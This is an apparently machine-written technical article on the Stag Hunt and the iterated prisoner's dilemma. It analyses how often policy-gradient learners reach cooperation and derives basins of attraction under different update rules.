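# Stag Hunt and the iterated prisoner's dilemma as tests of cooperative learning: how much a gradient learner defects in each, and why

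## The two games and the learner being tested

The Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In each game, both players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and both earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error while affecting one another's rewards, use the two games to test whether a learning rule leads to cooperation. The games are small enough that researchers can often calculate where learning will end before running an experiment.

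Both games are much older than their use as tests of cooperative learning. The Stag Hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) quotes. In it, hunters can take a deer only if each man stays at his post, yet any of them would leave it for a hare that came within reach. The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

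### The payoffs

Both games are symmetric between the two players, so four payoffs describe each game. R (reward) is a player's payoff when both cooperate, S (sucker) is the payoff for cooperating alone, T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, and P (punishment) is the payoff when both defect. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates (stag) | Partner defects (hare) |
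|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (stag)** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect (hare)** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game is a Stag Hunt when R is the largest payoff and S the smallest. T and P can fall in either order between them, or tie. Here a lone hare hunter gets 4 and each of two hare hunters gets 2. Hunting hares takes no partner, but a second hare hunter can lower the payoff because both may chase the same hare. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* gives this reason in discussing a well-known version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which R = 9, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7.

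The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs ordered T > R > P > S. The definition usually also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the numbers above, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

Changing one payoff can turn a Stag Hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's (2024) examples, R, S and P are 3, 1 and 2 in both games, while T is 2 in the Stag Hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish the games by the players' motives for defecting. A player may defect from fear, because defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating (P > S), or from greed, because defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating (T > R). Players have both motives in the prisoner's dilemma but only fear in the Stag Hunt.

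### Equilibria, and two ways to rank them

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. We can find the equilibria in which neither player randomises by checking the four cells. In the Stag Hunt, a player who leaves mutual cooperation drops from 5 to 4, and one who leaves mutual defection drops from 2 to 0, so both cells are equilibria. The other two cells are not, because the lone stag hunter can go from 0 to 2 by defecting.

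In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The Stag Hunt also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 5y on average and defecting earns 4y + 2(1 − y). The two are equal at y = 2/3, the cooperation threshold, and above it cooperating earns more. The general formula for the threshold is (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

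John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten offered two ways to rank equilibria when a game has several. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if the players earn more there than at any other, so stag is payoff-dominant here. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag earns 2.5 on average and hare earns 3, so hare is risk-dominant. In general, hare is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S, which is equivalent to a cooperation threshold above one half.

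Some Stag Hunts don't meet this condition. The threshold is exactly one half in Leibo and colleagues' example table (4, 0, 3, 1) and in Skyrms's version. It is three quarters in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (4, 0, 3, 3) and seven eighths in Aumann's. So if we know only that a learning rule was tested on the Stag Hunt, we know rather little about how hard the test was.

### What repetition adds

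In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play the same payoff table many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. If both know which round is the last, the argument for defecting in a single game applies to that round, since nothing follows it. They therefore also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists usually avoid this with a continuation probability γ, the chance after each round that another will follow. At γ = 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Most learning experiments instead multiply each later round's payoff by a further factor of γ, which has the same mathematical effect.

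Cooperation can be an equilibrium in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat is a policy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. At γ = 0.95, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat expects a total of 60. Always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 24. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 and 0 by turns, for an expected total of about 51. No policy earns more than 60 against tit-for-tat, so two tit-for-tat players, who always cooperate with each other, are in equilibrium. With these payoffs, they are in equilibrium whenever γ is at least 2/3.

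Always defecting also remains an equilibrium, and there are many others. The "folk theorem" of repeated games shows that when the future matters enough, almost any average payoff that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone can be achieved in some equilibrium. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) conclude in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that repetition makes cooperation possible, but that we can't tell from the equilibria alone which one the players will reach, because that depends on how they learn.

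### Policies with a memory of one round

A policy for a repeated game could depend on the whole history, but that is far too much to study, so most work on learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma uses memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round: both players cooperated (CC), the player cooperated and the partner defected (CD), the reverse (DC), or both defected (DD). A discounted game needs a fifth probability for the opening move. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this five-number form with the payoffs 3, 0, 5, 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

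The restriction costs less than one might fear. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) cites a result by William Press and Freeman Dyson: whatever long-run payoff a memory-one player gets against an arbitrary partner, it would get the same against some memory-one partner. The restriction also makes the sums easy. Two memory-one policies turn the game into a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one, with the four outcomes as states. A player's expected total is then

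V = p₀ᵀ(I − γM)⁻¹r

where p₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, M the probabilities of passing from each outcome to each other one, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the payoffs R, S, T, P. No simulation is necessary.

Three policies serve as landmarks. The vectors are those of Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*.

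| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Always defect and tit-for-tat do not depend on the player's own last move. Such policies are called reactive, and each is described by the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference p − q is the degree of reciprocity. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always defect and always cooperate, since neither depends on what the partner does.

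Win-stay lose-shift cooperates when both players last made the same move, so it is not a reactive strategy, and it can recover from mistakes. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting until another mistake interrupted them. But at the payoffs used here, a partner who always defects against win-stay lose-shift gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. With discounting, the defector does slightly better because the 5 comes first (a total of 61 against 60 at γ = 0.95), so win-stay lose-shift is not quite an equilibrium with itself.

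### The policy gradient learner

Policy gradient is about the simplest learning rule that one can write down for these games. Each learner holds some adjustable numbers, its parameters, that fix its policy. At each step it works out the direction in which a small change of its own parameters would most raise its own expected return, and moves a little that way. Both learners do this at once:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

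θ₂ ← θ₂ + α ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters, V₁ and V₂ the two expected returns, and α the step size. The symbol ∇₁ means the slope with respect to θ₁, with θ₂ held fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call a learner that updates this way the naive learner, because it treats its partner as a static part of the environment even though the partner is about to update too. A learner that cannot compute the slope exactly estimates it from rounds it has played.

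In a one-shot game a policy is a single probability of cooperating, x for one player and y for the other. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out this case for every game with two players and two actions. In the notation used here, the first player's slope is

∂V₁/∂x = (R − T)y − (P − S)(1 − y)

For the prisoner's dilemma this comes to −1 − y. It lies between −1 and −2 for every possible partner, so the learner always moves towards defection, and it moves fastest against a partner who always cooperates.

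Suppose the players start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.6, with step size 0.1. The slopes are −1.6 and −1.8, so one update takes the pair to x = 0.64 and y = 0.42. This update would have raised the first player's payoff from 2.12 to about 2.38 if the partner had not changed. Because the partner also updated, the first player's payoff fell to 1.77, and the partner's fell from 3.12 to 2.87. Both payoffs fell even though each learner took the step that was best for itself. After seven updates both probabilities reach zero and stay there, because the rule cuts off any step that would leave the range from 0 to 1.

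From the same starting point, the learners in the Stag Hunt end at mutual cooperation. The slope is now 3y − 2, which is negative when y is below the cooperation threshold of 2/3 and positive when it is above. The first update lowers x slightly, to 0.78, and raises y to 0.64. By the third update, y has passed the threshold and both probabilities are rising. Singh and colleagues proved that if such learners settle anywhere, they settle at a Nash equilibrium. The one-shot dilemma has only one, mutual defection, but the Stag Hunt has several, so the starting point determines which one the learners reach.

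An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that outcome, and the boundary between two basins is called a separatrix. In a two-action Stag Hunt, the basins are regions of a square, and the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger one. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) points out that with more than two strategies, the basins also depend on the payoffs of non-equilibrium policies, because learners pass through those policies as they learn.

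### What the comparison asks

The one-shot argument does not carry over to the iterated dilemma when policies have memory, because a partner may return cooperation and the gradient can then favour cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin, whose players pay a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, find that the gradient favours cooperating exactly when the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b. Repetition without memory changes nothing, since a learner whose whole policy is one probability cannot reciprocate. With memory, cooperative equilibria exist and the gradient can point towards them, yet Foerster and colleagues report that randomly started learners in the iterated dilemma still "learn to defect with high probability".

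Plain policy gradient usually failed to reach cooperation in either game, but it failed more often in the iterated dilemma. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, ran the plain rule 100 times on each game, and it reached cooperation in 27% of Stag Hunt runs and 8% of iterated ones. On a smoothed Stag Hunt in which each hunter chooses a degree of commitment, Mahesh and colleagues found that the rule reached stag from 36 of 81 starting points. Changing the payoffs in the Stag Hunt can make the gap between the games larger or smaller. We need to explain which features of the payoffs and policies set the size of the cooperative basin in each game, and why the basin is so much smaller in the iterated dilemma.

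## Calculating how often a gradient learner ends at hare in the Stag Hunt

In a two-action Stag Hunt, we can calculate what share of starting policies leads to each outcome if we know the payoffs, the distribution of starting policies, and the rule that turns a gradient into a new probability of cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2 and starting policies drawn uniformly at random, two gradient learners end at hare between 70% and 78% of the time, depending on the update rule.

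### The gain from cooperating

The slope that a one-shot learner follows is its gain from cooperating, which is how much more it expects to earn from stag than from hare when the partner cooperates with probability y:

gain = (R − T)y − (P − S)(1 − y)

The gain simplifies to D(y − c), where D = (R − T) + (P − S) and c = (P − S)/D is the cooperation threshold. The gain changes sign at y = c. For R = 5, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, D is 3 and c is 2/3, so the gain is 3y − 2.

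D multiplies both players' gains by the same number, so it changes how fast they learn but not where they end up. The threshold is therefore the only feature of the payoffs that affects the basins. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, use this to simplify the same Stag Hunt by subtracting 4 from a player's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag. In the new table, each player gets 1 for mutual stag, 2 for mutual hare and 0 otherwise, and learners follow the same paths as in the original.

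Average payoffs do not carry over in this way, because hare is the better equilibrium in the simplified table. Panageas and Piliouras divide the best possible payoff by the average payoff from learning. This ratio is about 1.15 for the simplified table and about 1.8 for the original Stag Hunt, even though the basins are the same.

We can draw any pair of policies as a point (x, y) in a square with sides of length 1. The lines x = 2/3 and y = 2/3 cut the square into four rectangles:

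- Both players start above the threshold in 1/9 of the square. Both gains are positive, so both probabilities rise and the players end at stag.
- Both start below the threshold in 4/9 of the square, and they end at hare.
- One starts above and the other below in the remaining 4/9. The player above the threshold has a partner who cooperates too rarely, and so moves towards hare. The partner moves towards stag. The outcome depends on which of them crosses the threshold first.

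Any rule that raises the probability of cooperating when the gain is positive, and lowers it when the gain is negative, must therefore reach stag from between 1/9 and 5/9 of starts. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves a matching upper limit: policy gradient finds stag with probability at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²), where ε = (R − T)/(P − S). This equals 1 − c², the chance that at least one player starts above the threshold. The exact share depends on what happens in the two mixed rectangles.

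### Two learners on the unit square

Suppose each learner's parameter is simply its probability of cooperating, so that it adds a small multiple of the gain to that probability. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma also step on the probabilities themselves. When the steps are very small, the two probabilities follow

dx/dt = 3y − 2

dy/dt = 3x − 2

The paths are easier to see if we add and subtract these equations:

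d(x + y)/dt = 3(x + y − 4/3)

d(x − y)/dt = −3(x − y)

The difference between the players' probabilities shrinks, while their sum moves away from 4/3 faster and faster. The sum keeps rising if it starts above 4/3 and keeps falling if it starts below.

Neither player moves at (2/3, 2/3), the Stag Hunt's randomised equilibrium. This point is a saddle, which learners approach along the line x + y = 4/3, called the separatrix, and leave along the diagonal x = y. A pair that starts exactly on the separatrix ends at the saddle, and every other pair ends at stag or hare.

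The starting points that lead to stag fill a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1), (1, 1/3) and (1, 1). Its two shorter sides each have length 2/3, so its area is 2/9, or about 22% of the square. The other 78% leads to hare. Cutting off steps at 0 and 1 does not affect these shares. Singh and colleagues show that learners never leave the rectangle where both are above the threshold or the one where both are below, and that they reach an edge only after entering one of the two.

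The table shows two pairs of learners with a step size of 0.1. In both pairs, one player starts at 0.9, well above the threshold, and the other starts below it. Each cell gives x, then y.

| Updates | Start with sum 1.4 | Start with sum 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85, 0.57 | 0.82, 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.52 |
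| 15 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the pair that starts at (0.9, 0.5), the less cooperative player passes 2/3 at the third update, while the other is still at 0.81. From then on, both do better by hunting stag, and they reach mutual stag at the ninth update.

In the pair that starts at (0.9, 0.4), the less cooperative player also becomes more cooperative at first, reaching 0.56. But the more cooperative player falls below 2/3 at the fifth update, and after that both learn to hunt hare. A difference of 0.1 in one player's starting probability changed each player's final payoff from 5 to 2.

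The same geometry works for any threshold c. The separatrix is x + y = 2c, and the share of starting points that reach stag is 2(1 − c)² when c is at least 1/2 and 1 − 2c² when c is smaller. For the Stag Hunts in the previous section, this share is 1/2 at a threshold of 1/2, 1/8 at 3/4, and 1/32 for Aumann's version, where the threshold is 7/8.

These exact shares can be much smaller than Tang and colleagues' upper limit. For example, with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, the limit is 5/9 and the share is 2/9. The gap grows in riskier games. Tang and colleagues also tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method, with R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1. They lowered S from −5 to −100, with ten runs at each setting. PPO rarely reached stag, and did so less often as S fell.

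The simple learner in Tang and colleagues' theorem takes gradient steps directly on its probability of playing stag. The exact share of its starts that reach stag is about 4% at S = −5 and 0.02% at S = −100. Tang and colleagues conclude that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε restarts to find stag, or about 100 at S = −100. But the exact share shrinks with the square of ε, so the average number needed at S = −100 is about 5,200.

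### How the policy's parameters change the share

Most programs store a policy as a logit, a number θ that can take any value, because a gradient step could push a stored probability below 0 or above 1. They calculate the probability of cooperating as x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Using a logit leaves the payoffs, the equilibria and the sign of the gain unchanged, but it changes how fast each player moves at different points in the square, which shifts the separatrix.

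Replicator dynamics are a useful intermediate case. In this model from evolutionary game theory, the probability of an action grows in proportion to the probability itself and to how far the action's payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. With two actions, this gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 2)

Panageas and Piliouras found the exact basins by looking for a quantity that stays constant as the players learn. We can find it by dividing one equation by the other and collecting the x terms on one side:

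(3x − 2)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (3y − 2)/(y(1 − y)) dy

The left side integrates to −ln[x²(1 − x)], and the right side to the same expression in y. So the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) never changes along a path. At the saddle x and y are equal and the ratio is 1, so it must be 1 along every path that ends there:

x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y)

One solution is the diagonal x = y, along which the players move away from the saddle. Dividing out the factor x − y leaves the other solution, x² + xy + y² = x + y, which is part of an ellipse. Solved for y, it is the separatrix:

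y = ½(1 − x + √(1 + 2x − 3x²))

To confirm that the players approach the saddle along this curve, Panageas and Piliouras note that the curve lies within the two mixed rectangles, where each player moves towards 2/3. The curve runs from the corner (0, 1) through the saddle to the corner (1, 0), whereas the straight separatrix meets the edges of the square at (1/3, 1) and (1, 1/3). The area under the curve is (9 + 2√3π)/27, or about 0.7364. This is the share of starts that ends at hare, and the remaining 0.2636 ends at stag. (In introducing the game, the paper puts the probability of *hare* at the mixed equilibrium at 2/3. The proof has it correctly as the probability of stag.)

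For a learner that takes ordinary gradient steps on its logit, the factor x(1 − x) enters twice. A change in θ changes x at the rate x(1 − x), so the slope of the expected payoff with respect to θ is x(1 − x) times the gain. The resulting step in θ then changes x by a further factor of x(1 − x):

dx/dt = [x(1 − x)]²(3y − 2)

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same squared factor for learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Its equation has an extra factor of 2 because each action has its own logit, but this factor affects only the speed of learning.

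*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that policy gradient on logits is close but not equal to replicator dynamics, and that the replicator equation comes from *natural* gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy. The software library *OpenSpiel* (2019) includes a method that removes one of the two factors by differentiating only with respect to the logits.

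The logit rule has a constant quantity too. The same separation of x and y shows that the difference H(x) − H(y) never changes along a path, where

H(x) = 2/x + 1/(1 − x) − ln(x/(1 − x))

The separatrix consists of the saddle and the points where H(x) = H(y) with x and y on opposite sides of 2/3. No simple formula gives y in terms of x, but we can solve for y numerically and compute the area above the curve. The square where both players start above the threshold contributes 0.1111, and the parts of the mixed rectangles above the curve contribute 0.1867, so the share reaching stag is 0.2978.

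| Update rule | Speed of x | Separatrix at threshold 2/3 | Share reaching stag | Share of mixed starts reaching stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the probability | gain | x + y = 4/3 | 0.2222 | 25% |
| Replicator dynamics | x(1 − x) × gain | x² + xy + y² = x + y | 0.2636 | 34% |
| Gradient on the logit | [x(1 − x)]² × gain | H(x) = H(y) | 0.2978 | 42% |

Shcherbinin and colleagues, whose learners use logits, found that plain policy gradient ended at hare 29.8% of the time in one of their sweeps, as expected from a threshold of 2/3.

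Logits help here because the factor x(1 − x) is small near 0 and 1, so players with extreme policies change slowly. At a start of (0.9, 0.3), the gains are −1.1 for the more cooperative player and 0.7 for the partner. With gradient steps on the probabilities, the more cooperative player's probability of playing stag therefore falls faster than the partner's rises. With logits, the speeds are −0.009 and 0.031, so the partner moves more than three times as fast and reaches the threshold first.

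We can work out where any such start leads without running the learners. If x is above 2/3 and y is below it, replicator dynamics lead to stag when y²(1 − y) is larger than x²(1 − x), and gradient steps on logits lead to stag when H(y) is smaller than H(x). From (0.9, 0.3), the logit learners reach stag, while the other two rules lead to hare. Replicator dynamics also lead to stag from (0.9, 0.4), the start that failed in the table of updates.

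Two experimenters could therefore run "policy gradient" on the same payoffs and correctly report cooperation rates of 22% and 30%. A new learning rule that beats a published baseline by a few percentage points may do so because it stores the policy differently.

### A threshold of one third

If the stag is worth 8 to each hunter instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged, the gain becomes 4y − 2(1 − y), or 6y − 2, and the threshold falls to 1/3. Stag is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff whenever the partner hunts stag more than a third of the time, even if the partner usually hunts hare.

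The earlier calculation still applies with stag and hare swapped, because the game has a threshold of 2/3 for hare when we describe each player by the probability of hunting hare. Gradient steps on the probabilities now reach stag from 7/9 of starts, replicator dynamics from 0.7364 and gradient steps on logits from 0.7022.

The order of the three rules has also reversed, so gradient steps on the probabilities, which reached stag least often before, now reach it most often. The slow-moving player who matters most is now one who starts near hare. Starting from (0.1, 0.6), gradient steps on the probabilities lead to stag because 0.1 + 0.6 is above 2/3, while the other two rules lead to hare.

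*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this reversal is general. In symmetric games with two players, two actions and two competing equilibria, gradient steps on the probabilities lead to higher average welfare than replicator dynamics exactly when the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

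Both rules belong to a family with a parameter q, where q = 0 gives gradient steps on the probabilities and q = 1 gives replicator dynamics. Sakos and colleagues also found a constant quantity for every q. Their plots for q from 0 to 10 show the basin changing steadily in one direction, which is evidence, but not proof, that the pattern holds for the rest of the family. The logit rule is not in the family, but it resembles the case q = 2, which has the same squared factor divided by x² + (1 − x)².

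When the threshold is exactly one half, the choice of parameters makes no difference. All three separatrices become the line x + y = 1, and half the starts lead to stag. An experimenter can avoid this complication when comparing learning rules by choosing payoffs with R − T equal to P − S.

### What the calculation assumes

The shares above apply when every starting pair of probabilities is equally likely, but experiments often use a different distribution. For example, a program that starts every policy close to one half would reach hare in every run at a threshold of 2/3 and stag in every run at a threshold of 1/3.

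Random logits do not necessarily give uniform probabilities. If we draw each logit from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a player starts with a probability above 2/3 only 24% of the time instead of 33%, and both players do so 6% of the time instead of 11%. In the smoothed Stag Hunt of Mahesh and colleagues, a hunter's commitment can be any real number, so the share of starts that end at hare is undefined until we choose a range of starts. The separatrix does not depend on this choice, so once we know where it lies, we can work out the share for any distribution of starting policies.

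The equations also describe learners that take very small steps, but step size matters little for gradient steps on the probabilities. Each update multiplies the distance of x + y from 4/3 by 1 + 3α, where α is the step size, so the sum cannot cross 4/3. With payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, the share of 2/9 is exact for any α up to 1/3. Replicator dynamics and logit learners follow curved paths, and a large step can carry them across the separatrix.

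Singh and colleagues prove that learners who take gradient steps directly on their action probabilities, with suitably shrinking step sizes, still earn the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium in the long run, but the proof does not determine which one. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) shows that step size can matter a good deal for learners that estimate the value of each action instead of following a gradient. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, their learning rate does not change the set of equilibria but can change the basins of attraction.

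Real learners usually estimate the gradient from sampled games, and the noise in these estimates can move a pair across the separatrix. Russell and colleagues model this by adding a random term to the logit equation. The average step is proportional to the step size α and the variance of the noise to α², so a smaller α gives less accumulated noise over the same amount of learning. Noise therefore has the most effect when the steps are large, and it rarely changes the outcome for pairs that start far from the separatrix.

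If random errors continue indefinitely, however, the starting point may eventually not matter. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) describes this for the Stag Hunt in finite populations, where the only state that is stable in the long run is everyone playing the risk-dominant action, which is hare when the threshold is 2/3. This drift affects logit learners less because the factor x(1 − x) also reduces the noise as a policy approaches 0 or 1.

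We have also assumed that both players learn at the same rate. Wolfe and Plotkin drop this assumption in some of their simulations and draw each agent's rate at random from a range. For gradient steps on the probabilities, Singh and colleagues' analysis of the saddle lets us calculate how unequal rates tilt the separatrix. If the second player learns four times as fast as the first, the separatrix becomes the line y = 2 − 2x, and the share reaching stag rises from 2/9 to 1/4. As the ratio of the rates grows, the share approaches 1/3. The slow player then hardly moves while the fast one adapts, so the outcome depends only on whether the slow player started above the threshold.

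Finally, the two players must be separate learners with separate starting policies. *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (Golman and Page, 2009) reports that in symmetric two-by-two games the basins are the same under a wide range of learning rules, including replicator dynamics. That result is consistent with the differences found here because it concerns a single population that plays against itself. Its starting point is one number, the initial probability of stag, and the population ends at stag whenever that number is above the threshold. With a threshold of 2/3, this happens for a third of uniform starts. The same holds for a program that trains one policy against a copy of itself. Neither can start in the mixed rectangles, the only places where the update rules lead to different outcomes.

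## Why the same learner defects from nearly everywhere in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a learner moves towards cooperation only when its partner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects, whereas in the Stag Hunt the partner only has to cooperate often enough. Few randomly chosen policies reciprocate this strongly, and learning often weakens reciprocity in those that do.

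### The gain from cooperating when the partner can respond

The calculation is simplest in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. (From here on, c means this cost and no longer the cooperation threshold of the Stag Hunt.)

Suppose both players use reactive policies, (p₁, q₁) and (p₂, q₂), in a game so long that the opening moves do not matter. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of rounds in which they cooperate, and r₁ = p₁ − q₁ and r₂ = p₂ − q₂ their degrees of reciprocity. Player 2 cooperates with probability p₂ after player 1 cooperates and q₂ after player 1 defects, so

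f₂ = p₂f₁ + q₂(1 − f₁) = q₂ + r₂f₁

Player 1's average payoff per round is V₁ = bf₂ − cf₁. If player 1 cooperates slightly more often, player 2's cooperation rises by r₂ times as much. Each extra unit of cooperation therefore lowers player 1's payoff by c and raises it by br₂.

The two parameters differ only in how often player 1 uses them. It uses p₁ after rounds in which the partner cooperated, a share f₂ of all rounds, and q₁ after the remaining 1 − f₂. Extra cooperation also echoes between the players, since each responds to the other, and the echoes add up to a factor of 1/(1 − r₁r₂). This gives the gradient that Wolfe and Plotkin derive:

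∂V₁/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) f₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂V₁/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c)(1 − f₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Both components have the sign of br₂ − c, because the other factors are never negative. The learner becomes more cooperative if the partner's reciprocity r₂ is above c/b and less cooperative if it is below. The other factors affect only how fast the learner changes and how the change is divided between p₁ and q₁. The table shows the gain br₂ − c for several partners when b = 2 and c = 1.

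| Partner's policy (p, q) | Degree of reciprocity | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Coin flip (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 |
| Always defect (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

A partner who always cooperates gives a learner the strongest possible reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but in the iterated prisoner's dilemma that partner gives no more reason than one who always defects. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, make the same point with two pairs of learners that both start at full cooperation. Two players who start out always cooperating learn to defect, while two who start with tit-for-tat keep cooperating.

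The threshold is a fixed number only in the donation game. For general payoffs, a formula from Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, implies that player 1 gains from cooperating when

r₂ > [(T − R)f₂ + (P − S)(1 − f₂)] / [(R − S)f₁ + (T − P)(1 − f₁)]

The numerator is what player 1 gives up by cooperating, and the denominator is what player 1 gains when the partner cooperates. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the right-hand side is (1 + f₂)/(4 − f₁). It is 1/4 when both players almost always defect and 2/3 when both almost always cooperate, so keeping cooperation going takes much stronger reciprocity than starting it.

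### How often random policies pass the test

If we draw p and q uniformly at random, each averages one half, so the policy cooperates half the time on average, but its average reciprocity, p − q, is zero. The policies with p − q above c/b fill a corner triangle of the unit square with two sides of length 1 − c/b, so a random partner meets this threshold with probability (1 − c/b)²/2. At c/b = 1/2, this probability is 1/8, and both players meet the threshold with probability 1/64. Exactly one player meets it in 22% of pairs, and neither does in 77%.

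The next table compares the two games at equal thresholds. In the Stag Hunt the threshold applies to the partner's probability of cooperating, and in the donation game to the partner's degree of reciprocity.

| Threshold | Stag Hunt: both players above | Donation game: one given player above | Donation game: both players above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 11% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
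| 0.1 | 81% | 40.5% | 16.4% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising. Even when the learner gives up almost no payoff by cooperating, half of all random partners discourage it from doing so, because they cooperate more after it defects than after it cooperates.

These shares describe only the first step of learning. Wolfe and Plotkin also averaged that step over all reactive partners at c/b = 1/2 and found that both components of the gradient were negative for every learner policy. Even a learner that starts at tit-for-tat therefore moves towards defection on average.

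The same authors followed 1,000 isolated pairs that started with uniformly random reactive policies, adding a little random noise to each update. By update 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs cooperated in fewer than 5% of rounds, and the other 1.1% remained near full cooperation. The cooperating pairs had started with cooperation rates between 43% and 87%, so they were not simply the most cooperative pairs at the start. Their share is close to 1/64, but they need not be the pairs in which both players initially passed the test, because reciprocity changes during learning.

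McAvoy and colleagues found much the same with memory-one policies, payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and exact gradients. They ran 500 fixed pairs at a time, in games averaging 10,000 rounds. The average payoff fell to just above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, because only a few pairs learned to cooperate.

### Why one reciprocating player rarely rescues the pair

In the Stag Hunt, a player who starts above the threshold can draw the other towards stag, because each player's cooperation encourages the other's.

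This feedback often fails in the iterated dilemma because the partner responds to a learner's reciprocity, which can fall while its cooperation rises. Subtracting the second component of the gradient from the first gives the change in reciprocity:

dr₁/dt = (br₂ − c)(2f₂ − 1) / (1 − r₁r₂)

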